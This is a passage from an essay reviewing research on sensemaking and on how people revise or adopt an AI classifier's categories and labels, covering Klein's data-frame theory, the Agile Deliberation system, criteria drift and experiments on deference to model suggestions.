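Weick also described people going back and forth between particulars and explanations. But he was writing about organisations, and Sieck and colleagues took up his concept because nobody had developed it as an account of individual thinking. Klein's theory explains well how the men at Mann Gulch took the foreman's supper as a sign that the fire was minor. It explains much less about how their roles broke down, or whose account of the fire the others would accept.

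Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card studied intelligence analysts and organised their account around the information analysts handle. *Schools of sense-making*, a page on the Cynefin wiki, summarises it as two loops. In the foraging loop, analysts search for material and filter it. In the sensemaking loop, they arrange what they have kept into an explanation, which can send them back to search again. This makes the theory compatible with Klein's, but the two lead to different tools. A designer who follows Pirolli and Card might help an analyst find and sort more documents. Klein's group doubts that more data will help someone who has the wrong frame. The 2007 chapter suggests software that keeps track of an analyst's anchors, including those she considered and dropped, so that she can return to them when her explanation fails.

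### Is a frame too elastic to test?

The theory counts stories, maps, scripts and plans as frames, so it's hard to think of an organised belief that isn't one. Klein, Moon and Hoffman themselves introduced the word as a metaphor. The theory also has a name for whatever a person does next, reframing if Joe changes his mind and preserving the frame if he doesn't, so neither outcome could count against it. Even people who know the theory well can find it hard to apply. For example, Phillips and Battaglia write in one passage that Joe's doubts began with the second runway and in another that they began with the trees.

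Attfield, Fields and Baber, in *A Resources Model for Distributed Sensemaking*, like the theory but think the word "frame" covers two things. One is general knowledge, such as which radios an army uses at each level of command. The other is a belief about the case at hand, such as which unit sent a particular signal. They compare the two to a blank pre-flight checklist and one that a pilot has filled in for today's flight. They add that people usually combine several frames, and that the theory includes little about values. What people want affects what they notice. At a house fire, the commander looks for danger to the crew, an arson investigator studies the colour of the smoke, and an insurance agent looks for what can be saved.

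Separating general from specific frames would make the theory easier to test, because researchers could assess people's general knowledge before showing them any evidence and then predict what they will notice. Ormerod, Barrett and Taylor (2005) came close to this with detectives in *Investigative sense-making in criminal contexts*. In their preliminary results, striking details of a case brought to mind scripts based on legal definitions of crimes, and those scripts guided how the detectives interpreted the rest of the case. The law already defines these crimes, so the researchers didn't have to infer the frames entirely from what the detectives said later.

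Klein, Moon and Hoffman give the best reply to the charge of elasticity. They argue that the theory makes testable predictions in five areas and contradicts common beliefs in each. For example, they predict that skilled people commit to a frame early and do better for it, because a definite expectation is easier to prove wrong. This contradicts the common advice to keep an open mind for as long as possible. Commoncog says that a single expert who succeeds by keeping an open mind would refute the theory, but then suggests checking whether that person is really a top performer. For a fair test, researchers would have to rank people by their results before looking at how they reason. The experienced officers who wanted to suspend judgement on the Afghan governor are at least a difficulty for the prediction.

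This reply defends the predictions, but it gives less support to the central claim that frames determine what counts as data. Much of the evidence for that claim comes from researchers who read accounts of real incidents, identified frames in them, and revised the theory as they went, from four parts in the first year to six activities in the second. This method is sensible for building a theory but provides only a weak test of it.

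Berret and Munzner (2022), in *Iceberg Sensemaking*, raise a different objection to earlier models of sensemaking. They think these models rest on positivist assumptions, roughly the idea that facts exist independently of whoever interprets them. This objection isn't entirely fair to Klein, who holds that people construct their data. But nearly all his cases have an answer that somebody eventually finds. Joe was over a particular part of Ohio, and the baby had an infection. Someone deciding whether a creamy salad is healthy food may never find anything that proves her wrong.

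## How do a user and a classifier revise a category together?

The best argument for letting people revise a classifier's categories over several rounds is that people often find out where they draw a line by looking at cases close to it. For example, if no fact can settle whether a creamy salad is healthy food, a person has to decide, and she may need to look at many salads before she can.

### People change their categories as they label

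A person's idea of a category shifts while she labels items for it, so her early labels stop matching her later ones. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues called this concept evolution in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (2014). In *Better Machine Learning Through Data* (2016), a talk about this and related work, Amershi reports that nine machine-learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, an expert's two labels for a page matched 81.7 per cent of the time.

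However, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) found in *Consistency is Key* that people who label text answer inconsistently about a quarter of the time, across four kinds of task. The nine experts were quite consistent by that measure. The direction of their changes is better evidence that they changed their minds. For six of the nine, significantly more pages moved one way than the other. We would expect this if they had tightened or loosened a standard, whereas careless slips should go both ways about equally.

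Kulesza and colleagues' remedy was to let people make named groups inside "yes" and "no". Someone who changes her mind can then move a whole group at once, as with Simard and colleagues' botanical garden pages. With groups available, people revised their labels significantly more often and also labelled more consistently. These results are compatible because a person who changes her standard has to revise her old labels to match the new ones.

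The nine experts weren't checking a model's answers, so a standard that changes halfway through isn't in itself a sign of ratification.

### Insight, or a reaction to the outputs?

Language models complicate this, because a person may be learning from the model's outputs. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine industry practitioners grade the names a language model had picked out of 100 tweets. The practitioners marked outputs as good or bad and settled on criteria that an automatic checker would apply to the rest. They discovered the criteria they needed for grading as they graded. Shankar and colleagues call the resulting change in criteria "criteria drift".

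Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they met a new kind of mistake. This seems insightful, since nobody can list every possible mistake in advance. More worryingly, the same five also reinterpreted their existing criteria to fit the model's behaviour better. Two of them first required every name the model extracted to be a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require this only of most names. From the new criterion alone, we can't tell whether they realised that the strict rule would reject a useful answer over one stray word or simply lowered the standard to one the model could meet.

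Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because the practitioners were adapting them to the outputs they saw. They compare this to courts, where standards develop with new cases, and to teachers who update a marking scheme as they see what students get wrong. The teacher comparison supports revision, since adding a line about a common error isn't giving in to the students. But a teacher who started giving full marks for most of the right steps, because few students managed all of them, would be lowering the standard.

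*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) compares the criteria people wrote before and after seeing outputs. Ten experts (five dietitians and five maths teachers) and ten lay people first wrote criteria after reading only the question a chatbot would answer, then revised them after reading three answers. Five language models did the same. Criteria drifted again, and after reading the answers all three groups wrote criteria about features those answers happened to have.

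This suggests that drift is partly a reaction to whatever is on the screen. But experts also wrote new criteria in response to errors in the answers, and lay people in response to gaps, while the language models did neither. A person can't recognise an error without some standard from outside the answer. The dietitians had such standards. One wanted any recommended cereal to have less than 20 per cent of the daily value for added sugar, and at least 10 per cent for fibre and for protein. Someone who starts with thresholds like these will probably drift less than someone who starts with only the words "healthy food".

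Seeing more outputs can also make people stricter. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models, voters can declare both answers bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from 2023 and 2024 on pairs of models that never changed. In fourteen pairs that voters often judged in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent. The same voters became harsher over time, which fits the idea that better models had raised their expectations. They didn't become harsher immediately after seeing a strong model's answers, so their standards seem to depend on long experience rather than on the last answers they saw.

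The stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024. So while people's verdicts on whether an answer was good enough drifted, their choices between two answers held steady. A classifier's user makes the first kind of judgement, such as whether a salad counts as healthy.

### How Agile Deliberation works

Wang and colleagues began their work on Agile Deliberation by interviewing five professional content moderators and studying 20 category definitions that moderators had written at work. The moderators usually split a category into parts and then searched for awkward cases. For the category "beautiful images", for instance, they considered an industrial site that had become a park and asked how to treat mixed scenes. Even these experts found the search slow and often frustrating, so the Agile Deliberation system searches for awkward cases for the user.

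The first step is to split the category. The user types a short description, such as "healthy food", and a language model proposes sub-categories. The system shows photos of each, and the user decides whether that sub-category belongs in the category, belongs outside it or doesn't matter. After this stage, one definition included healthy dishes, such as salads and grain bowls, and healthy drinks, such as smoothies and fresh juice. It excluded processed food, raw ingredients, and pictures in which the food wasn't the main subject.

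Next, the system looks for borderline photos. The standard technique is to pick photos that the classifier scores close to 0.5, assuming these are the hard ones. Wang and colleagues rejected this technique because a vision-language model's confidence is a poor guide to what people find ambiguous. The model may be very confident about a photo that people would hesitate over, or unsure about one they would find easy.

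A language model describes kinds of cases that the current definition leaves unclear, such as "salads with heavy mayo dressings". An image search by meaning finds 50 to 100 photos for each description, and the system sorts them into groups of similar photos. It then samples 25 photos from one group, favouring groups where the user has often disagreed with the model or written comments. For each photo, the system prompts the model to pick a label, assume that the user would pick the opposite one, and explain what gap in the definition could account for the difference. About five photos with the same kind of gap form a batch, so that each batch raises one question, such as how much cream is too much.

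The user sees the model's label and explanation for each photo and then gives her own label. If the labels differ, she adds a short reason. A language model expands her reasons into full sentences and writes five new versions of the definition, and the system chooses one.

### One definition over two rounds

The rule for choosing is:

dₜ₊₁ = argmax F1(f(d′), Lₜ), over all d′ in Cₜ

Here Cₜ is the set of candidate definitions in round t, and f(d′) is the classifier that results when the model applies candidate d′. Lₜ is the set of photos the user has labelled so far, with her labels. "Argmax" means the system takes the candidate with the highest F1 score. In practice, it first keeps the three candidates that do best on the latest batch, then applies the rule to those.

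Suppose a user starts with the definition above, which includes salads and fresh juice. The numbers below are invented to show how the rule works. In round one she labels five salads with creamy dressing. She accepts two with a light drizzle and rejects three with a heavy coating, commenting that there is too much cream. In round two she labels five fruit drinks, accepting three and rejecting two with added sugar. The table shows how some of the candidates do on all the photos labelled by then.

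| Round | Candidate change to the definition | Rightly accepted | Wrongly accepted | Missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exclude any dish with creamy dressing | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | Allow salads with any dressing | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0.57 |
| 1 | Exclude heavy creamy dressing but allow a light drizzle | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 2 | Exclude food and drink with added sugar or cream | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0.75 |
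| 2 | Exclude drinks with syrup or whipped cream | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0.83 |

In round one, the system picks the line about a light drizzle, although the model still applies it wrongly to one heavily dressed salad. In round two, the candidate about sugar or cream gets all five drinks right, but the system rejects it because it would exclude the two lightly dressed salads that the user accepted earlier. The system instead picks a candidate that gets one drink wrong but is consistent with her decision about salads.

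This protects the user from a careless rewrite but can also work against her. Suppose the sugary drinks convinced her that even a light drizzle is too much. The candidate about sugar or cream now describes her view, but the rule still rejects it because her two old salad labels count as much as her new ones. She can edit the definition by hand, but unless she also changes the old labels, they will count against her new view again in the next round. Wang and colleagues built the system for people whose categories change, but the rule treats every past label as her current opinion. One practitioner in Shankar and colleagues' study also kept to earlier grades, without any rule requiring it, and twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with them.

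### Which parts of sensemaking the system takes over

Wang and colleagues' steps closely match Klein's data-frame theory if we treat the definition as the frame and the photos as the data, although the researchers don't draw on that theory.

| Step | Data-frame activity | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the category into parts | Seeking a frame | The system proposes and the user chooses |
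| Finding borderline photos | Questioning the frame | The system |
| Labelling and commenting | Questioning the frame, or preserving it if she decides that an awkward photo doesn't matter | The user, after seeing the model's label |
| Adding or changing a line | Elaborating the frame | The system, using her comments |
| Scoring the candidates | Comparing frames | The system, using her labels |
| Putting the category on a new basis | Reframing | The user, by hand |

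The last row follows from the instructions Wang and colleagues wrote for the language model. When the model revises a definition, it may add a line about what to include or exclude, or change an existing line, but it has no instruction to start again. After several rounds, a user might realise that she cares about whether a diabetic relative could eat the food every day, not about kinds of dish. Adding lines about dressings and juices won't turn the old definition into that one. She would have to rewrite it herself, and nothing in the process prompts her to.

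Klein's claim that frames define what counts as data also applies literally here, because the system generates its searches from the current definition. If the definition lists kinds of food, the searches will tend to find borderline kinds of food. The model's instructions also include looking at related categories, which widens the search somewhat.

Still, the system does work that people do badly alone. Participants who revised by hand ran an average of 7.3 searches for borderline photos and often stuck to one kind of ambiguity. One kept searching for healthy food next to fried food. Another said, "sometimes I don't know what is the borderline for my definitions". Participants who used Agile Deliberation saw more kinds of ambiguity, including meals full of carbohydrates and dishes still being prepared. This fits Lehman and Veinott's finding that "what if" questions helped only when somebody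 else supplied them.

The user decides the labels and gives the reasons, and the system does most of the rest. That could be enough for meaningful judgement. A judge in court doesn't choose which cases come up either, but the verdicts are still the judge's. Unlike most judges, though, the user sees a proposed decision before making their own.

### What the evaluation found

Wang and colleagues recruited nine people from their own organisation, none of them professional moderators. Each took part in two sessions of about 90 minutes, one using Agile Deliberation and one revising by hand. In the manual sessions, participants searched for photos and edited the definition themselves, and they could borrow from a definition that a language model had expanded automatically. After working on a definition for about 45 minutes, each participant labelled 200 test photos, and Wang and colleagues compared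 these labels with the classifier's.

The two categories were "healthy food" and "paid to play", a real moderation category for clickbait images that promise unrealistic rewards for online entertainment.

| Category and method | F1 with the short description | F1 with the automatic expansion | F1 with the participant's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to play, Agile Deliberation | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
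| Paid to play, by hand | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Healthy food, Agile Deliberation | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Healthy food, by hand | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Each score measures agreement with the participants' own labels, and the two groups contained different people, so the higher score for manual revision on healthy food (0.79 against 0.58) doesn't show that revising by hand is better. The manual group started at 0.82, so its members already largely agreed with the model about healthy food and revision had little to fix. The other group's ideas were much further from the model's. A score of 0.58 for people with unusual or complicated standards could be a greater achievement than 0.79 for people with ordinary ones.

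Having each person use both methods on the same category would have solved this problem, but participants would already have decided where the boundary was by the second session. Wang and colleagues therefore gave each person a different category each time and compared gains instead of final scores. Agile Deliberation gained 11 points for "paid to play" and 10 for "healthy food", while working by hand gained 8 points for the first and lost 3 for the second.

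Even comparing the gains is unreliable, because each of the four combinations had an average of only four or five people, and a group that starts at 0.82 has less room to improve. Wang and colleagues also tried the finished definitions on two other models from the Qwen family. For "healthy food", Agile Deliberation again had the larger gain on both. For "paid to play", the order reversed, with manual definitions gaining 15 points to Agile Deliberation's 6 on the smaller model, and 12 to 10 on the larger one. Agile Deliberation's advantage may therefore depend partly on the model that helped to choose the definitions.

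All nine participants preferred Agile Deliberation, and they rated it as significantly less effort and less stressful. They rated how well they had expressed their ideas at 5.56 with the system and 5.11 by hand, and how easily they had made a comprehensive definition at 4.11 and 4.00. Neither difference was significant. In interviews, participants said the system made borderline cases easier to find. It clearly saved them work, but the ratings provide little evidence that it helped them say what they meant. We would also expect lower effort if people were mostly approving suggestions.

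### Did the model move, or did the person?

The main weakness of the evaluation is that participants labelled the test photos only after working with the system. Wang and colleagues used these labels to calculate every score, including those for the short description. The rise from 0.48 to 0.59 therefore shows that the final definition predicts participants' final opinions better than the short description does, but it doesn't show what they thought an hour earlier. A participant who had always thought creamy salads were unhealthy could get the same score as one who took that view from the model's explanations during the session.

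The scores are evidence against the simplest kind of ratification, in which participants just adopt the model's original view. If they had done that, the short description would have matched their final labels well, but it scored only 0.48 in both Agile Deliberation groups. They also didn't just adopt the definition a language model would have written without them, since the automatic expansion scored only 0.53 and 0.50. Their choices, labels and comments probably account for much of the remaining gain.

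Users may have picked up distinctions during the session that they wouldn't have made otherwise. For "healthy food", precision rose from 0.33 to 0.44 while recall fell from 0.99 to 0.84, so the finished definitions mostly added exclusions. The system had proposed some of those exclusions in the first few minutes.

By a rough calculation from the average precision and recall, the "healthy food" group that revised by hand accepted more than twice as many of the test photos as the group that used Agile Deliberation. Wang and colleagues suggest that the manual group had an easier idea of the category, which is quite possible with so few people. Or seeing batch after batch of doubtful food may have made the other group stricter. However, the same calculation for "paid to play" gives a smaller difference in the opposite direction, so the system doesn't always make people stricter.

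People's standards can drift enough to account for an apparent improvement in a model. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) describes a language model that researchers tuned to match people's ratings of scientific ideas. In a second wave of ratings, the AI's idea scored higher than before, but the same people also rated an unchanged human idea 0.44 points higher. Once the researchers subtracted each person's own drift, no gain remained. Wang and colleagues had no such unchanged item for comparison. They could have asked participants to label some photos before and after the session, although properly measuring whose standards had changed would take more than that.

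### Mocha, Promptimizer and KeySI

Gebreegziabher, Glassman and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories*, present Mocha, a system that learns rules users can read. From a few labelled restaurant reviews, it might learn that a review containing "delicious" or "good" is about the product. A language model then writes counterexamples, which are sentences that fit the rule but that the language model would label differently. For instance, a review calling breakfast "good but overpriced" fits the rule but is really about the price. The user labels the counterexamples, and Mocha updates its rules.

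Gebreegziabher and colleagues compare this to negotiating over what a sandwich is. If a user first defines a sandwich as meat between two slices of bread, the system shows her grilled cheese, which her rule excludes but the language model counts as a sandwich. She may then decide that any filling counts. In Klein's terms, Mocha shows her two frames side by side and lets her compare them. Agile Deliberation instead compares candidate definitions by F1 score and gives her the one that scores highest.

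The counterexamples only cover disagreements between the rule and the language model, though. If both reject open sandwiches and the user would accept them, no counterexample will show her the disagreement. She will notice it only if she comes across an open sandwich in the ordinary data. She also sees the language model's suggested label on each counterexample before accepting or rejecting it, so here too she risks adopting labels instead of judging them.

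In the study, 18 people used three versions of the system for 25 minutes each. They labelled an average of 84.6 items when Mocha highlighted the words that differed between the original sentence and its counterexample, compared with about 70 in the other two versions. Rule-based counterexamples without the highlighting were no faster to label than ordinary ones. Participants also reported understanding the data and the model better. Faster labelling is useful, but it can result from either a clear comparison or approving the model's output with little thought.

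Readable rules let the user check whether the model has understood her. Dasgupta, Battula and colleagues (2026), in *Rationalize*, argue that users should be able to object that a model's concept is too broad, not only that its answer is wrong, because otherwise they can't reliably tell whether the concept has changed as they intended. The paper proposes this design without testing it in an experiment, and it leaves open whether a model follows the rewritten rules.

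People also seem to want a say in how a filter's instructions are rewritten. *Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025) lets users steer the automatic rewriting, and the 16 people in its lab experiment significantly preferred this to a fully automatic method. Ten YouTube creators then used a tool based on it to manage their comments for three weeks. The lab participants' preference doesn't show that their judgement had more influence on the result, but the creators had time to see how their filters worked on real comments.

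*KeySI* (2026) describes a system in which the user does more of the questioning herself. The system adjusts text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place similar texts close together, to fit the keywords and groups she chooses. In one task with no correct grouping, participants began with a rough idea and revised it after seeing what the system retrieved. One used the keyword "bag" to collect texts about accessories, noticed that some were about dog bags, and moved those to a group called "Exclude". Participants liked being able to refine the groups, and one said it "allowed me to solidify the subjects that I'm looking for".

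The participant noticed the dog bags without a model's help, but probably already knew that they didn't belong with accessories and learned only that the keyword was too broad. People can often spot that kind of mistake as soon as they see the results. With the creamy salad, the user may have no settled view to check the results against, so she depends much more on which salads the system shows her and what it suggests about them.

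## Do people correct the model or adopt its labels?

A user who agrees with the model's label for a photo of a salad may have judged the photo herself, or she may have just accepted the label. To find out how often people just accept the label, researchers compare people who see a model's suggestions with similar people who don't. In most of these experiments, the people who see the suggestions give answers much closer to the model's.

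People who check labels in practice often have no such comparison. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark for AI-assisted feedback on proposed US regulations, takes all its labels from models. One of the researchers checked a sample with the model's label in view and upheld 97 of the 102 labels that could be decided. The researchers acknowledge that this was a verification check, not a blind one. Someone labelling the same items without seeing the model's labels might also have agreed with the model 95 per cent of the time, or far less often.

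### Vaccine conversations in New York

Schroeder and colleagues measured how large that difference can be. In a preregistered experiment, 410 crowdworkers produced more than 7,000 annotations, mostly of 200 quotes from group conversations about Covid-19 vaccines and community support in New York. Community workers had already written a codebook of 20 themes, such as "Not wanting to get the virus". Five people read each quote and chose the themes that applied, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

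A control group saw only the quotes. Three other groups also saw the themes GPT-4 had picked. One saw them in a list headed "Suggested tags", another saw the same list headed "Suggested tags from AI", and the third saw them already highlighted on the form.

| | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GPT-4's themes that a majority chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| Share that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
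| GPT-4's mean F1 score against the majority labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Average seconds per quote | 54 | 66–79 |
| Quotes labelled "Basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |

The 0.79 and the 19 come from the group with the plain list. The overlap varied little between the three groups, so knowing that the suggestions came from AI made little difference.

Majority voting makes the model's influence look stronger than it was on any one person. If each of five people independently has a 45 per cent chance of choosing a theme, a majority will choose it about 41 per cent of the time. If each person's chance rises to 70 per cent, a majority will choose it about 84 per cent of the time. A rise of 25 percentage points in each person's chance can therefore raise the majority's by more than 40. But researchers normally use the majority's labels, so their results reflect the larger shift.

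The F1 score rose entirely because the people's reference labels changed, as GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons. The F1 score for Llama 3.1, a second model, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way when people had seen its suggestions. A team that tests its classifier against labels people have reviewed could therefore report good performance for a classifier that would look mediocre against independent labels.

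People who reviewed suggestions took longer than the control group, possibly because they also had to rate the suggestions. They were more confident in their answers and felt they understood the task better. They did no worse than the control group on test questions with a fairly clear answer, so they probably weren't clicking through without reading. But their confidence is weak evidence that their labels were better, for the same reason that the Mann Gulch crew's confidence was weak evidence about the fire.

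The rare theme shows how this could mislead someone who uses the labels. The codebook had three personal motives for getting vaccinated. In the control group's labels, 21 of the New Yorkers' quotes mentioned not wanting the virus, 16 mentioned getting back to normal, and only 4 mentioned basing the decision on data. When coders labeled the same quotes with GPT-4's suggestions, the count for data rose to 19 and tied for second with getting back to normal. A health department planning a campaign would conclude from the first set of labels that data had persuaded hardly anyone. Using the second set, it might print leaflets about trial results.

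We don't know whether the control group's labels or the assisted ones are better. Crowdworkers choosing among 20 themes may simply overlook one, and a suggestion can remind them of it. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of labelling what texts reveal about their speakers, a model labelled the speaker of "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as probably vegetarian, which the human annotators had missed. But GPT-4's version of some themes may also have differed from the crowdworkers'. Its F1 score for "Health Education & Support" was 0.20 against the control group's labels and 0.76 against the assisted ones. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that in such cases people's categories shifted towards the model's.

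### Errors that outlast the model

When a task has a right answer, following a wrong label is clearly a mistake. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, used a very easy task of this kind. Participants diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in pictures of tissue. Some also saw a diagnosis from a fictitious AI, which was always wrong about pictures with 40 per cent dark cells and 60 per cent light ones (or the reverse, for half the participants) and right about all the others.

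In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, those who had the AI got an average of 2.2 of the ten misleading pictures wrong, compared with 0.7 for those who did not. The difference was 0.59 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. The next two experiments, with 199 and 197 people recruited online, added a second phase in which some people lost or gained the AI.

| Experiment and group | Errors on misleading pictures, first phase | Second phase |
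|---|---|---|
| Second: AI, then no AI | 35% | 18% |
| Second: no AI in either phase | 6% | 5% |
| Third: AI, then no AI | 37% | 33% |
| Third: no AI, then AI | 7% | 37% |

People who had worked with the AI kept making its mistakes when they later worked without it, which Vicente and Matute call inherited bias. Practising alone first did not protect people, as the last row shows, although Vicente and Matute had expected it to. In the third experiment, 81 per cent of participants noticed that the AI made mistakes, so noticing them was not enough to prevent the bias either.

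The second phase also included five pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells. The AI had never labelled such pictures and the instructions didn't cover them, so they resemble borderline cases. In the second experiment, people who had used the AI classified an average of 2.9 of the five in the direction of its error, compared with 2.2 for those who hadn't. In the third, the figures were 3.7 and 2.7. People seem to have extended the AI's mistake to cases where they had no rule of their own. A user who has never thought about how to classify creamy salads is in roughly the same position.

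These effects are averages, and individuals varied widely. In the first experiment, the AI group made 2.2 errors on average with a standard deviation of 3.2, so some people probably followed the AI almost every time while many others hardly did. The unaided phase came immediately after the assisted one, so the experiments don't show whether the bias would last a week. But it lasted long enough to matter for studies like Agile Deliberation, in which participants labelled the test photos soon after working with the model.

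### People give way to a machine more than to a person

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) compared the influence of AI with that of other people. Participants saw twelve faces for half a second and judged whether they looked more sad or more happy on average. They then saw an answer from an AI or another person and could change their own. They changed it 32.7 per cent of the time when an AI disagreed with them and 11.3 per cent of the time when another person did. The difference was about one standard deviation, with 50 people in each group.

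The researchers then swapped the names. People changed their answers in 31.8 per cent of disagreements when they saw human answers labelled as an AI's, and in 16.8 per cent when they saw the AI's answers labelled as a human's. So most of the difference came from believing the answer was an AI's. Naming the AI made little difference in the New York experiment, perhaps because the alternative there was an unexplained list of "Suggested tags" on an official form, which people might reasonably trust more than one other participant's guess.

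The AI in this experiment labelled 65 per cent of the pictures sad, when only half of them were. Participants' own first answers gradually shifted the same way, from 49.9 per cent sad before they worked with the AI to 61.4 per cent in the last block of trials. They gave these answers before seeing the AI's label for each picture, so they can't have been copying it. Working with other people produced no such shift, though those people were also less biased than the AI. A user who labels hundreds of photos over several rounds would therefore not remove the model's influence by giving her own label first, because she may have absorbed its standard from earlier photos.

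### Which mistakes people miss

People find some kinds of error much harder to catch than others. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors themselves. Participants caught 82 per cent of misspelt figures and about 77 per cent of figures from the wrong year or category of emissions. They caught only 31 per cent of figures that were in the table but broke the written rules about what to count.

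Checking a figure against a rule is closer to what a classifier's user does than spotting a typo is. But this experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show whether the suggestions caused the misses or the rules were just hard. In one case, the AI's figure was correct but people needed specialist knowledge to see why. Only 21 per cent accepted it, which looks more like confusion than deference.

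Beck and colleagues also found that people rejected fewer figures when they had to supply the correct one. They let more wrong figures through, but they also rejected fewer correct ones. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did, and a bonus for accuracy made no clear difference. Agile Deliberation also makes disagreeing more work than agreeing, because users have to write a reason only when they disagree with the model.

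### Adopting the whole list of categories

A list of categories determines which labels anyone can give, so a flaw in it can affect many items, while a wrong label affects only one. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four policy experts identified topics in interviews with people who shape India's AI policy. Two of them worked without GPT-4, found 14 and 21 topics, and merged these into a list of 27. The other two started from a list of 22 topics that GPT-4 had produced. They mostly grouped or deleted GPT-4's topics and seldom added new ones, ending with 14 and 12, which they merged into a list of 12.

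All four then debated and settled on a final list of 20 topics. Five of these were missing from GPT-4's list in any form: civil society advocacy, transportation, policy institutions, academia, and policing and surveillance. Most of the five came up rarely, but civil society advocacy covered 16 per cent of the first set of interviews. Experts insisted on keeping policing and surveillance even though it covered only a small part of the text. If all four had started from GPT-4's list, perhaps nobody would have raised that topic.

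This is the strongest evidence that people can approve a frame as well as a label, although it comes from only two pairs of experts reading different interviews. In Klein's terms, the list determines what counts as data. An analyst without a category for policing might file a passage about police cameras under technology and have no reason to think she had missed anything. The sub-categories that Agile Deliberation proposes carry a similar risk.

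The experts then applied the final list to new interviews, each doing one with GPT-4's suggestions and one without. Their average agreement with GPT-4, corrected for chance, was 43.9 per cent without suggestions and 71.5 per cent with them. They also worked more than twice as fast with suggestions, unlike the crowdworkers in New York. But one expert's agreement rose from 29 to 84 per cent and another's only from 60 to 62. Choi and colleagues report an extremely small p-value, but they calculated it from paragraphs rather than experts, so it is little evidence about experts other than these four.

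Nyaaba, Min and colleagues (2026) report more hopeful results in *Human–AI Collaborative Inductive Thematic Analysis*. They followed three experienced researchers who used a GPT-based tool to analyse interviews about teacher education in Ghana. The tool proposed codes, which are short labels for passages of text. All three researchers rewrote some codes, rejected others and added their own, often because the AI's codes were too literal or missed the speaker's emotion.

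The researchers had their own reasons for those edits. But nobody analysed the same interviews without the tool, so we can't tell which codes the researchers would have come up with alone. Choi's experts also edited their list, but most of its topics still came from GPT-4. The number of edits is therefore a poor measure of independence. *ROBoto2* (2025), which presents a tool for experts who assess clinical trials, acknowledges that counting how often experts change the model's output can't rule out that seeing the output influenced what they left unchanged.

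### Do experts resist better?

Crowdworkers have little knowledge of the subject and not much at stake, so we might expect specialists to be better at resisting a model's mistakes. Most of the evidence on specialists comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists. Very experienced ones did better, but their share still fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

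Doctors answer more accurately with a system that is usually right. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin diseases, saw an AI's answer and its sources, and could then revise their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The AI led them to correct 110 wrong answers and to abandon 23 right ones. Physicians who were right when the AI was wrong kept their own answer in 31 of 48 cases, so they did not simply defer to it.

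However, that resistance depended on how physicians read the sources. They kept their own correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases when they thought at least one source supported the AI's wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought none did. The researchers didn't control which sources looked convincing, and physicians who already doubted their answer may have been more likely to see support for the AI's. Still, the pattern fits Weick's view that people stop looking once they have a plausible story. Pictures explaining the AI's reasoning may not fix this. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which such pictures failed to undo the harm from biased advice.

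Other medical studies suggest that harm is rare. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 5,264 diagnoses that pathologists made with AI help. In 9.1 per cent of them, the pathologist had been wrong without the AI and was right with it. In only 0.2 per cent, the pathologist went wrong by adopting the AI's error. But this low rate may be due more to the AI making few errors than to pathologists catching them.

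*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, where researchers looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. They couldn't distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. This suggests that people may copy less in ordinary work than in laboratory experiments. The evidence is weak, though, because two sets of notes can look alike overall even if the chatbot changed some decisions about individual patients.

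Experts also gain less from a model's help. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, the model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and the improvement was much smaller when the suggestions were biased.

Medical experts can resist a wrong suggestion because they know facts that contradict it. A moderator judging creamy salads has nothing comparable to rely on unless she already has a firm standard of her own, as the dietitians in Szymanski and colleagues' study did.

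### Moving towards the model can be learning

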